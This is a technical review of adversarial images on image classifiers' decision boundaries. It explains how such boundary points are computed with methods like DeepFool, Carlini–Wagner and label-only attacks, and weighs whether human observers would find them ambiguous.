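# Adversarial Images on a Classifier's Decision Boundary and Whether Humans Find Them Ambiguous

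## What a boundary image is and what it tests

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "container ship". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps using millions of numbers adjusted during training on labelled photographs. Every picture of the right size gets a label, so a classifier divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one per label, with borders between them. People also sort pictures into cats and ships, and presumably have borders too, although these can't be calculated from a formula. A boundary image is a picture constructed to lie on a network's border, exactly or within a stated tolerance. If everyone who looks at it clearly sees a cat, the network's border is in a different place from theirs.

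### Logits, ties and the decision boundary

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a list of 150,528 numbers. From this list, x, the network computes a raw score f_i(x), called a logit, for each class i, and chooses the class with the highest logit. The softmax formula, p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j), turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It keeps the classes in the same order, and equal logits give equal probabilities. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest.

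Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of images for which f_i(x) = f_j(x). With more than two classes, the definition must also require both logits to exceed every other logit. Otherwise, an image that the network confidently labels "frog" would be on the boundary between trucks and ships whenever the truck and ship logits were equal. With this condition, the margin on the boundary is zero, and crossing the boundary changes the network's predicted class.

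Two images can both count as ties but differ in how much probability the tied classes hold. Suppose a network with three classes, cat, dog and ship, gives one picture probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and another 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The first picture has a margin of zero. The second has a margin of ln(0.34/0.33), about 0.03, which a loose tolerance would count as a tie. But a person who reacted as the network does would say "a cat or a dog" to the first picture and "no idea" to the second. Because the margin doesn't distinguish these cases, an experimenter should also report the probabilities of the tied classes.

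Paiton and colleagues added a condition to their search to keep it from ending at a uniform output, where no class wins. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, steer towards the cat-or-dog kind of tie by setting a target that gives two classes a probability of one half each. The usual penalty for missing that target, the average of −ln p over the two classes, is 0.71 for the cat-or-dog picture and 1.09 for the flat one. The lowest possible value is 0.69.

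Even probabilities of 0.49 and 0.49 are weaker evidence than they seem that an image resembles both classes. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two high logits can therefore give the same pair of probabilities as two low ones, provided the third class's logit is lower by the same amount in each case. An ordinary classifier also has no label for "none of these".

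### Perturbations and adversarial examples

An experimenter usually reaches the boundary by starting from a photograph and adding a perturbation δ, a change to each of the photograph's numbers. Two measures of the perturbation's size are common. The l2 length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l-infinity size is the largest change to any one number. The two measures can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting all 150,528 numbers by 0.01 gives an l-infinity size of 0.01 and an l2 length of 3.9, whereas shifting a single number by 0.5 gives 0.5 for both. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size the experimenter allows.

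Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, give the standard definition of an adversarial example. It is an image that the network labelled correctly until a perturbation no larger than ε made it choose a wrong label. In the targeted version, the attacker also picks the wrong label in advance. In the paper's example, different perturbations to a photograph of bananas make the widely used network ResNet-50 label it a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, though none shifts any value by more than 0.01.

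Most descriptions of adversarial examples also say that people would keep their original answer. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, object to including this in the definition, because it would rule out adversarial examples for humans by definition. The objection has some force for boundary images, since how people classify them is what we want to find out. Still, "adversarial example" ordinarily means an image that people and the network classify differently, and it is convenient to keep the term for that.

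Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that tiny, often invisible perturbations could make a network mislabel images it had classified correctly, and that the attacker could choose the wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It computes such a perturbation in one step from the network's gradient, which describes how changing each pixel value moves the score. Later attacks mostly repeat that step many times.

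The main defence is adversarial training. During training, the program perturbs each photograph, within a size limit, to mislead the current network, then adjusts the network to give the original label anyway. Paiton and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained this way with one trained without adversarial examples (a standard network). Both were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The standard network labels 95% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 2% once perturbations of l2 length 0.25 are allowed. The adversarially trained network drops from 91% to 80%. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of such a picture, a length of 0.25 is about one step on the 255-step scale of brightness. The boundary of a standard network therefore runs very close to nearly every photograph. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) reports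 the same for genuine images in pixel space and concludes that closeness there is not a good sign of whether a picture has been tampered with. Closeness can hardly be a sign of ambiguity either, because even clear photographs are close to the boundary.

### Why the familiar examples lie past the boundary

The adversarial banana is almost certainly not a boundary image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks, the procedures that search for adversarial examples, into two families. Fixed-budget attacks search for the perturbation within ε that causes the worst error, while minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. These aims conflict because a more confident wrong answer requires a larger perturbation.

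FGSM and its repeated form, projected gradient descent (PGD), are fixed-budget attacks. They lower the probability of the true label as far as they can, so they typically use the whole budget, as *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 2 on a photograph, which gives the right class a probability of 0.88, and the margin falls steadily to zero as the perturbation's l-infinity size grows to 0.005. An attack with a budget of 0.01 continues past the boundary to a margin of 2 in favour of the wrong class, which then has a probability of 0.88. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes adversarial examples similarly, as a short walk to the boundary and then an equal distance beyond it.

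Minimum-norm attacks stop at the decision boundary or just past it, which is why *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) calls them "zero-confidence" attacks. But PGD is the field's standard attack, and Wichmann and Geirhos used it for the banana, so most published adversarial examples are probably well inside the wrong region. If people see only a banana at the full perturbation budget, they will presumably see only a banana at the boundary too, where the image contains less of the same perturbation. But if they waver at the full budget, we can't infer how they would see the boundary image.

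### The shared-border argument

The reason to expect anything at all from boundary images is an argument that Wei and colleagues put forward as a hypothesis. Perturbations that strongly affect networks also influence people to some degree, so networks and people may have similar perceptual boundaries; if they do, samples from a network's boundary should look ambiguous to people. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

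1. The network and the person have the same border between class A and class B.
2. At their own border, a person finds A and B about equally plausible.
3. The image x lies on the network's border between A and B.

It follows that x is ambiguous to the person. If people instead plainly see A, premise 1 must be false, at least at x, because anyone can check premise 3 by running the network and premise 2 is close to what "border" means for a person. Finding that x is ambiguous supports premise 1 much less strongly, because it shows only that the two borders roughly agree at x. They are surfaces in a space of thousands of dimensions and could cross there but be far apart everywhere else. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of experiments in which a perturbation designed on a network also shifts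 human judgements. They argue that partial correspondence between the two systems would be enough to produce that result.

Premise 1 has some support. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) studies networks that have to tell whether a drawn curve crosses itself, a task where the correct border between the classes is known. Only 6% of ordinary samples lay within a small fixed distance of that border, measured in the compressed coordinates of an image generator, compared with 53% of the samples that the networks got wrong. Ordinary mistakes therefore cluster near the true border, where pictures are understandably hard to classify.

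Those samples, however, were unmodified. A search for a boundary image finds the point on the network's boundary nearest to the photograph, and the boundary may well be wrong there. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) draw this as two sets of lines, the boundaries of the task and those of the trained model, which only approximate each other. Adversarial examples come from the gaps between them. On this account, a network's boundary could mostly match people's and still yield boundary images that look clear to them.

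### Four things a person may see

Say the starting photograph shows a ship, and an experimenter has altered it until the network's logits for "ship" and "car" are equal. A person who looks at the result may see:

- *Only the ship.* The network's border cuts through territory that the person counts as ship. Whatever the perturbation added counted as evidence of a car for the network and not for the person.
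- *Both.* The picture looks like something between the two, or has features of each. This is what the shared-border argument predicts, and it supports a shared border at this one point.
- *Neither.* The alteration has spoiled the ship without producing a car. The person's border between ships and cars may not pass anywhere near such a picture, so premise 2 gives no prediction about it.
- *Only the car.* The person changed their mind earlier on the path than the network did. The borders differ here too, with the network's lying on the far side of the person's.

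When people see neither class in a boundary image, the result is harder to interpret. Researchers have long known of "fooling images", unrecognisable patterns that a network labels with high confidence. These show that networks and people judge differently, but Reznik and colleagues point out that they test category borders less directly, because training teaches a classifier to distinguish object classes from one another but not from arbitrary non-objects. A boundary image that looks like noise shows that the network gives scores to noise, which is a less important finding than a misplaced border between ships and cars.

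Wei and colleagues generated their digits instead of altering a photograph, so no class counts as the original, and they use a coarser scheme. They call an image a success if the two intended digits together get at least 80% of responses and each gets at least 10%, a bias if they reach 80% together but one gets less than 10%, and a failure otherwise. "Bias" combines the two outcomes in which people see a single class, and "failure" covers both unrecognisable pictures and pictures of some third digit. Because success is measured across a group, an image can count as a success without any one person finding it ambiguous, for example if half the participants firmly see a 3 and the other half firmly see a 7.

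### A tie in the network is not ambiguity in the observer

A picture is perceptually ambiguous to an observer who finds two classes plausible for it, whereas a tie means only that two numbers are equal in one particular network. The same ship can lie on the boundary of one network and well inside the "ship" region of another, as it often must when adversarial training has moved the boundary outward. Calling a near-boundary picture ambiguous is therefore a further claim that has to be tested with observers. *LADDER* (2022), which presents a method of making training images near a boundary, describes two of its pictures as hard even for humans to judge. Paiton and colleagues are more guarded. They remark that a ship altered by an l2 length of 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by 1.2 is still clearly a horse, and conclude that no fixed length makes a picture ambiguous.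 These are their own impressions, but the horse example is enough to support that conclusion.

Berghoff and colleagues illustrate adversarial examples with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube whose front face seems to jump between two positions. The analogy between two error-prone systems is fair, but it is misleading if it suggests that the pictures are alike. The cube lies on a boundary between two human interpretations, while the adversarial banana is far from any such boundary.

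Wichmann and Geirhos firmly distinguish adversarial examples from ambiguous images. Ambiguous images are special pictures, such as the duck-rabbit or hybrids that combine the coarse shapes of one scene with the fine detail of another. Adversarial examples worry researchers because an attacker can make them from arbitrary pictures, including the clearest. Boundary images of a standard network can also be made from arbitrary pictures, and they need an even smaller perturbation. If people shared such a network's boundaries, a barely visible change could make nearly any photograph look like two things at once. That is hard to believe, so the most likely outcome for standard networks is that people see only the original class.

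Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no perturbation of at most 0.01 per value will make a person classify the bananas as a crocodile. They call this the crocodile conjecture and grant that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether it is true. They would accept evidence against it from an experiment in which people choose between "banana" and "crocodile" with the picture in central vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. A person can find a boundary image ambiguous by hesitating between the two labels without switching to "crocodile", so the conjecture could be true even if some boundary images are faintly ambiguous. The conjecture also covers only small perturbations. With a large enough ε, anyone can turn the bananas into a crocodile by pasting in a picture of one, so the argument from arbitrary pictures is much weaker for a network whose boundary lies far from the photograph.

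## Computing a point on the boundary

To put a photograph on a network's decision boundary, an experimenter has to find a perturbation that brings the margin to zero. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the smallest such perturbation. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers have to search for the perturbation. The search methods differ in how much of the network the experimenter must be able to inspect and in what they guarantee about the result. Nearly all of them were first developed as attacks. An attacker only needs the label to change and can stop slightly past the boundary, so most of the methods need a small correction to bring the margin to zero.

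### The exact solution for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant: f(x) = w·x + b. The sign of f decides the label, and its absolute value is the margin. The boundary f(x) = 0 is flat, and the list of weights, w, points at right angles to it. The shortest route from x to the boundary therefore runs along w. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the solution, in which ‖w‖ is the l2 length of w:

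distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

perturbation = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

For example, if f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the starting point is x = (3, 4), then f(x) = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance to the boundary is 20/5 = 4. Adding the perturbation −(20/25) × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2) to x gives the boundary point (0.6, 0.8), where f is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

The boundary is farther away in every other direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) shows that, in the linear case, the distance along a direction is the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the shortest path. If we change only x₁, the cosine is 3/5 and the boundary is 4/0.6 ≈ 6.7 away. With 150,528 input values, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/388, so the boundary in that direction is several hundred times farther away than along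 the shortest path.

The nearest boundary point also depends on how we measure the size of the change. For the l-infinity measure, we divide by the sum of the absolute weights, here 7. Both coordinates therefore move by 20/7 ≈ 2.86, and the nearest boundary point is (0.14, 1.14) instead of (0.6, 0.8).

With more than two classes, each other class has its own flat boundary with the current class. The distance to that boundary is the gap between the two classes' logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the class that has the second-highest logit. For example, if a photograph's "ship" logit is 2 above "car" and 3 above "truck", and the weight differences have lengths 1 and 3, then "car" has the second-highest logit, but its boundary is 2 away and the boundary with "truck" is only 1 away.

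### A tie spread over 150,528 values

Suppose a linear classifier takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the margin is 3. The weight vector has an l2 length of 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.88, so the boundary is 3/3.88 ≈ 0.77 away. Reaching it changes each value by about 0.002. Ordinary image files store 256 levels per value, spaced 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 apart, so this is about half a level. Each change lowers the margin by only about 0.00002, but all 150,528 together lower it by 3.

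A person would have great difficulty seeing such a change. The perturbation's lighter and darker values follow the signs of the weights, which could look like random speckle rather than like the second class. So an image can reach a tie without gaining visible features of the second class.

Real networks aren't linear, but they can be just as sensitive. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an extreme case with Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner made it mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is at most one grey level.

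### DeepFool's repeated linear steps

DeepFool applies the linear formula to a nonlinear network. It computes the logits and their gradients at the current picture and treats the gradients as fixed weights. It then takes the step that would reach the nearest boundary of the resulting linear classifier, and repeats the process from the new picture until the label changes.

For two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For example, suppose f(x) = x² − 4, with the boundary at x = 2. Starting from x = 4, where f is 12 and the slope is 8, the first step goes to 4 − 12/8 = 2.5. The next steps reach 2.05 and then 2.0006. The sequence gets very close to the boundary but never crosses it, so the label never changes. To cross it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. To produce a tie, it is better to leave out this extra 2%, which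 would turn f = 0 into f = −0.4 in the two-number example above.

The method needs the network's logits and gradients, so in practice the experimenter needs a copy of the network. It is fast and gives small perturbations. On GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, the perturbation's l2 length averaged 0.19% of the photograph's, compared with 4.7% for the one-step FGSM attack. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. It also moves toward whichever boundary seems closest at each step, so the experimenter can't choose the second class. Restricting the steps to one pair, such as ship and car, lets the experimenter choose it, but a third class may then score higher than both.

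### The penalty method

Carlini and Wagner let the experimenter choose the target class t from the start. They look for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ)

where g(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of f_i(x′) − f_t(x′), −κ ).

The inner part of g is the amount by which the target's logit trails the highest of the other logits. With κ = 0, g reaches zero when the two logits are equal and stays at zero beyond that point. Moving past the boundary would only lengthen the perturbation, so the minimum lies on the boundary. A larger κ pushes the image into the target region until the network labels it with more confidence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks, notes that with κ = 0 a slight further change may restore the old label. This is a weakness for an attacker, but an image on the boundary should behave this way.

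The constant c sets the weight given to g relative to length. In the example with 150,528 values, c = 0.2 puts the minimum only halfway to the boundary, because beyond that point the added length outweighs the reduction in g. From about c = 0.4 upwards, the minimum is at the boundary. A very large c would in principle give the same answer, but in a real network the first steps then move towards the target regardless of length, and the search ends at a poor solution. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of bisection with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each.

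The attack computes g from logits because probabilities barely change near a photograph that the classifier labels confidently. For one loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the photograph and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c worked all the way from one to the other. The attack also rewrites each pixel value as (tanh(v) + 1)/2 and searches over v, which keeps the pixel value between 0 and 1.

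The method needs full access to the network. It doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, since gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall. It also doesn't guarantee the intended tie. When g = 0, the target's logit equals the highest of the other logits, but that logit may belong to "truck" instead of "ship", the class of the original photograph.

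Newer methods mostly avoid repeated runs for different values of c. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled seven of them in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Their own method, APGD_min, is a version of the PGD attack that keeps a separate perturbation budget for each picture. It sets the first budget from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, similar to the formula above. When the label changes, it shrinks the budget towards the size of the smallest perturbation that has changed the label so far. Otherwise it enlarges the budget, so the search approaches the boundary from both sides. This rule comes from an earlier method, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN). ALMA, another of the assembled methods, adjusts the penalty weight during the search. Each run in these experiments used at most 1,000 forward and backward passes combined.

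### Bisection between two images

Bisection requires only two images, one that the network labels "ship" and one that it labels "car". The experimenter averages them value by value, runs the network on the average, then substitutes the average for whichever image has the same label. Each round halves the distance between the two images, so 20 rounds divide it by about a million.

Logits change continuously with the image, so the straight line between two images with different labels must contain a point where classes tie for the highest logit. Bisection therefore always closes in on some boundary, but it may not be the ship–car boundary, because a midpoint can be labelled "truck". The search in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) returns a failure in that case. The line can also cross the ship–car boundary several times, and the search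 finds only one crossing, which can be far from the nearest boundary point.

The choice of ends strongly affects the picture. The midpoint between two unrelated photographs is a double exposure, in which people may see both objects whatever network the experimenter uses. Karimi and colleagues use ends that resemble each other. They train an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to alter ship images just enough for the classifier to label them "car". A second autoencoder alters the results until the label returns to "ship". They then bisect between the two altered images, which lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. *ABLE* (2025) gets such a pair from ordinary attacks, by increasing the allowed perturbation until an attack succeeds and then attacking the resulting image to bring back the original class.

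The easiest way to move the output of any attack onto the boundary is to bisect between the original photograph and the adversarial example, even if the example is far past the boundary. If the margin falls at a constant rate from 2 in favour of the right class to 2 in favour of the wrong one, the first midpoint is a tie.

A search also needs a stopping rule. Karimi and colleagues stop when the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than a small threshold, for example 0.0001. If both probabilities are near one half, this threshold corresponds to a margin of about 0.0002. But in a network with 1,000 classes, the two leading classes might each have a probability of only 0.002, and the same threshold would allow a margin of 0.05. A threshold on the margin itself avoids this problem. It requires logits or probabilities, though, while the halving needs only labels.

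An experimenter can also bisect along a chosen direction from a single image, rather than between two images. Paiton and colleagues did this for 100 random directions within each set of directions they studied. Some lines left the permitted range of pixel values before reaching the boundary. In the worst case, about 40% of the directions gave a valid boundary image for the standard network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

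### Methods that need only the chosen label

Commercial image-recognition services often return a label and little else. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack for this situation. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label, either random noise or, if the experimenter wants a particular class, a photograph of that class. Each round has two moves:

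1. A small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original photograph the same.
2. If the label is still wrong, a small step towards the original photograph.

The program undoes any step that brings back the right label, so the image moves along the wrong side of the boundary as it gets closer to the photograph. The program also adjusts the size of the sideways steps so that about half of them keep the wrong label, which is the proportion expected when the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the step.

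The method works surprisingly well given how little information it uses, but it requires an enormous amount of computation. The table gives Brendel and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50, with the median squared change converted into grey levels.

| Method | Typical change per value | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.07 grey levels | 7 | 37 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 grey levels | 16,000 | 16,000 |
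| Boundary Attack | 0.08 grey levels | 1,200,000 | 0 |

In one run, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat. Brendel and colleagues report that after about 10,000 calls to the network, people clearly identify the picture as a cat and it has no trace of the dog, although the network still labels it "Dalmatian". They report no formal test with observers, but their description fits the calculation for the linear classifier.

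*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reduced the number of calls by using information from steps that the Boundary Attack discards. The method first bisects to the boundary. There it tries many tiny random changes and averages them, after reversing the sign of those that bring back the original label. The average points roughly straight across the boundary, as the gradient would. The method takes a step in this direction, deeper into the wrong region, and then bisects back towards the original photograph, usually reaching a boundary point closer to the photograph than the last one.

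The estimate is reliable only very near the boundary, so the bisection has to be fine. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), the bisection stops when the remaining interval is d^(−3/2) times the distance to the photograph, where d is the number of input values. If d is 150,528 and the starting interval is as long as that distance, this takes about 26 halvings. A later label-only method, *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), also uses labels to halve intervals, but it moves through an image model's compressed codes instead of through pixel values.

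Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the search converges to a stationary point, where the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property, but much more distant points can have it too, so the search may not find the nearest one. The proof assumes two classes, a smooth boundary and access to the true gradient, so it doesn't directly cover the label-only version on an ordinary network.

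### Why a found distance is only an upper bound

If a search finds a tie at a distance of 0.77, the boundary is at most 0.77 from the photograph, but there may be a closer point in a direction the search didn't try. Excluding that possibility requires ruling out every smaller perturbation. If the margin can never fall by more than L per unit of distance, the boundary is at least margin/L away. For the linear classifier, L is ‖w‖ and this bound is exact. For deep networks, the provable values of L are usually far too large to be useful, and Paiton and colleagues call an exact solution infeasible.

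The bound can be very loose. FGSM's average perturbation on GoogLeNet was about 25 times as large as DeepFool's. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) nevertheless uses FGSM to bound the distance because it is quick. Its figures are valid upper bounds, but they probably overstate the distance greatly.

Searches that take their gradients from the probabilities can fail on some networks. Defensive distillation, an early defence, inflates a network's logits during training, so the probabilities saturate at 0 and 1 and the usual gradients vanish. Brendel and colleagues found that FGSM failed completely on such a network for handwritten digits. The Boundary Attack still worked, with a median squared change of 0.0042 compared with 0.0036 on the undefended network, so distillation had hardly moved the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which take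 their gradients from the logits, succeeded on every image even with distilled networks.

The simplest precaution is to run the search several times from different starting points. Carlini and Wagner choose new starting points at random, no farther from the original image than the best solution so far. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at two different perturbations of similar size. One photograph can therefore have several boundary images at almost the same distance, and a single search finds one of them by chance.

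Comparing attacks is a stronger test of whether a perturbation is close to the smallest possible. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of attacks and showed that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. They found five programming errors, and many implementations returned the last image of a search instead of the best one. For each image, they use the smallest perturbation that any attack finds as the best estimate of the true minimum.

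Scionis and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that combines several methods, adds random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes, and keeps the smallest perturbation found for each picture. They score a combination by how closely it matches the best results from the whole pool of methods, with 100% for a perfect match. On 13 networks not used to choose the combination, it scored between 98.4% and 99.95% for l2 perturbations, using 12,000 passes per picture. On the hardest of these networks, it scored 96.7% with 4,000 passes, and further searching brought only small gains. However, the score wouldn't change if every method in the pool had missed a closer point. All of these methods also follow gradients, so at least one label-only search belongs in the comparison.

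The right-angle property also provides a direct test for l2 perturbations. At the nearest boundary point, the perturbation should be parallel to the gradient of the margin, except at pixels that have reached 0 or 1. In the first example, (−2.4, −3.2) is parallel to (3, 4). If the perturbation isn't parallel to the gradient, moving the image along the boundary would bring it closer to the photograph.

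How much this matters depends on the claim. The shared-border argument requires only that the image is on the boundary, even if it is twice the minimum distance away. But the claims that people find the nearest boundary image ambiguous, or that one network's boundary is farther away than another's, depend on the quality of the search.

### Checking the finished image

All the searches treat pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file has only 256 levels per value. In the example with 150,528 values, each value has to move by 0.508 of a level to reach the boundary. If the starting photograph came from such a file, rounding increases each change to a full level, and the margin becomes 2.9 in favour of the wrong class instead of zero. If the photograph's margin had been 2.9 instead of 3, each value would have moved by 0.491 of a level, and rounding would have erased the perturbation.

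This problem arises in practice with ResNet-50. The typical change is 0.08 grey levels, so at most about 3% of the values can have moved by half a level or more, and rounding would remove nearly all of the perturbation. An ordinary image file may therefore be unable to store the nearest tie of a standard network.

Carlini and Wagner repair the damage from rounding by greedily changing one pixel value at a time, and report that this never failed to restore an attack. An experimenter can use the same procedure to bring the margin back to zero. In the linear example, moving 76,500 of the 150,528 values by one full level each is enough. This raises the l2 length from 0.77 to 1.08, which is still very small, and each further adjustment changes the margin by only 0.00004. The experimenter should measure the final margin on the saved file that participants will see. The file should be in a lossless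 format, since JPEG compression changes the pixel values again.

The experimenter should also check on the same file that no third class has a higher logit than the tied pair. DeepFool restricted to one pair can return an image that fails this check without warning. The penalty method can tie the target with an unintended class, and rounding can reorder three classes whose logits were almost equal. If a third class has the highest logit, the experimenter has to search again, either from another starting point or with the constraint that both logits in the pair exceed all the others.

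## Choosing which boundary point to show

A photograph has many possible boundary images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and requiring the "ship" and "car" logits to be equal removes only one dimension, so the boundary between those classes is a surface with 3,071 dimensions. Some images on it look like ships, some look like cars, and presumably the great majority look like noise. What people see therefore depends on both the network and the boundary point the experimenter shows them.

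Experimenters usually choose the boundary point nearest to a photograph. They can also search in other directions from the same photograph, or choose a boundary point between two photographs.

### Fifty directions from one photograph

The nearest boundary point gives people the least reason to see both classes, because the search finds the smallest change that produces a tie and so tends to preserve whatever people recognise in the original. Paiton and colleagues looked for other perturbations around a photograph. Their program finds a short perturbation that changes the label, then finds others that also change it, each at right angles to all the previous ones. Two perturbations are at right angles, or orthogonal, when the products of their corresponding values add up to zero.

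At each step the program minimises 1/L + κ‖δ‖, where L is −ln p for the correct class, ‖δ‖ is the perturbation's length, and κ is a weight the program sets by bisection. The first term falls as the correct class loses probability. Every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, and a wrong class must have the highest logit, though the experimenter doesn't choose which one. Paiton and colleagues ran the search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, that both the standard and the adversarially trained network labelled correctly. They stopped after 50 directions per image.

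The boundary around these photographs must bend, because a linear classifier could not have 50 of these directions. With two classes it would have only one, since moving at right angles to the weight vector leaves the margin unchanged. With ten classes it would have at most nine, if we ignore the limits on pixel values.

The boundary also stays close to the photographs in later directions. The accuracy figures that Paiton and colleagues give for the first ten directions imply that an l2 length of 0.25 reaches the standard network's boundary from nearly every photograph in the first direction and from 89 of the 100 in the tenth. A length of 0.5 is enough for all 100 images in all ten directions. For the adversarially trained network, a length of 1 is enough for 60 images in the first direction and 19 in the tenth, and a length of 2 is enough for 97 in the first and 81 in the tenth. The distance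 grows more slowly than the number of directions, and most of the growth is in the first few.

The boundary could still be farther away between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues used bisection to find the boundary along random combinations of them, then compared the farthest boundary point they found with the longest of the original perturbations. Distances mostly changed smoothly, but around some images the boundary was much farther away between the directions. This happened less with the adversarially trained network. The sampled distances are probably biased low, because they exclude lines that left the permitted pixel range before reaching the boundary. Even so, a CIFAR-10 photograph seems to have a continuous range of boundary images at similar distances.

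A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, showed the same pattern, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images, probably because most pixels are already close to pure black or white and have little room to change. An experimenter who uses digits therefore has fewer boundary points to choose from.

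### Visible changes are not always ambiguous

Paiton and colleagues report that perturbations become noticeable at about direction 20 for the adversarially trained network and only beyond direction 50 for the standard one. If that is right, all 50 boundary images of a standard network look like the original photograph, and choosing a different one won't make people see the second class.

The choice of direction might matter for the adversarially trained network. Some of the ships it labels "car" have gained parts that look like wheels. The ship that Paiton and colleagues thought could pass for a car comes from direction 11, and the horse that stayed clearly a horse comes from direction 1. If spread evenly over the picture, either perturbation would shift each value by five or six steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The threshold of about 20 can only be rough, since the ship's perturbation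 is well below it and no experiment with observers supports the threshold.

Other work also finds that a perturbation's length does not reliably predict what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that slightly shifting or rotating a photograph produces a large pixel distance, though people can hardly tell the two versions apart. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in a behavioural study that no p-norm, including l2 and l-infinity, fits human perception of small changes. Several alternatives also failed, including distances computed from a deep network's internal representation.

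*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports more favorable results for distances based on a network's internal responses to two images. In its study with human annotators, one such distance, LPIPS, correlated well with how easily people noticed a perturbation. LPIPS may therefore be better than l2 length for matching boundary images by visibility. It still wouldn't measure ambiguity, because people can plainly see a smear across a picture of a horse and still recognize the horse.

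### How the boundary bends

Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature. At any point, a surface has principal curvatures, one for each of a set of orthogonal directions along it. On a sphere of radius r they all equal 1/r, and on a flat surface they are zero. Here, a curvature is positive if the boundary bends in towards the photograph and negative if it bends away. The calculation requires a smooth network, so they trained versions with a smooth activation function, which hardly affected accuracy. They used 50 of the test images and ten directions for each.

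Every boundary point had some positive and some negative curvatures. For the standard network, the average curvature near photographs tended to be negative. Boundary points between a photograph and its adversarial example were more curved on average than points between two test photographs. The boundary reached by altering one photograph therefore differs in shape from the boundary between two photographs, and human results for one kind of point may not apply to the other. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, and more near the photographs.

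*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) had already described the boundary near natural images as flat in most directions, strongly curved in a few, and biased towards negative curvature. The curved directions were largely the same across images. Exact curvature values from older work need some caution, though. Paiton and colleagues tested two earlier formulas on spheres, where the correct curvature is known. For a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, whose curvature is 0.1, one formula was off by 0.01 and the other by about 150,000. They allow that the earlier studies may have computed correct values for their own cases.

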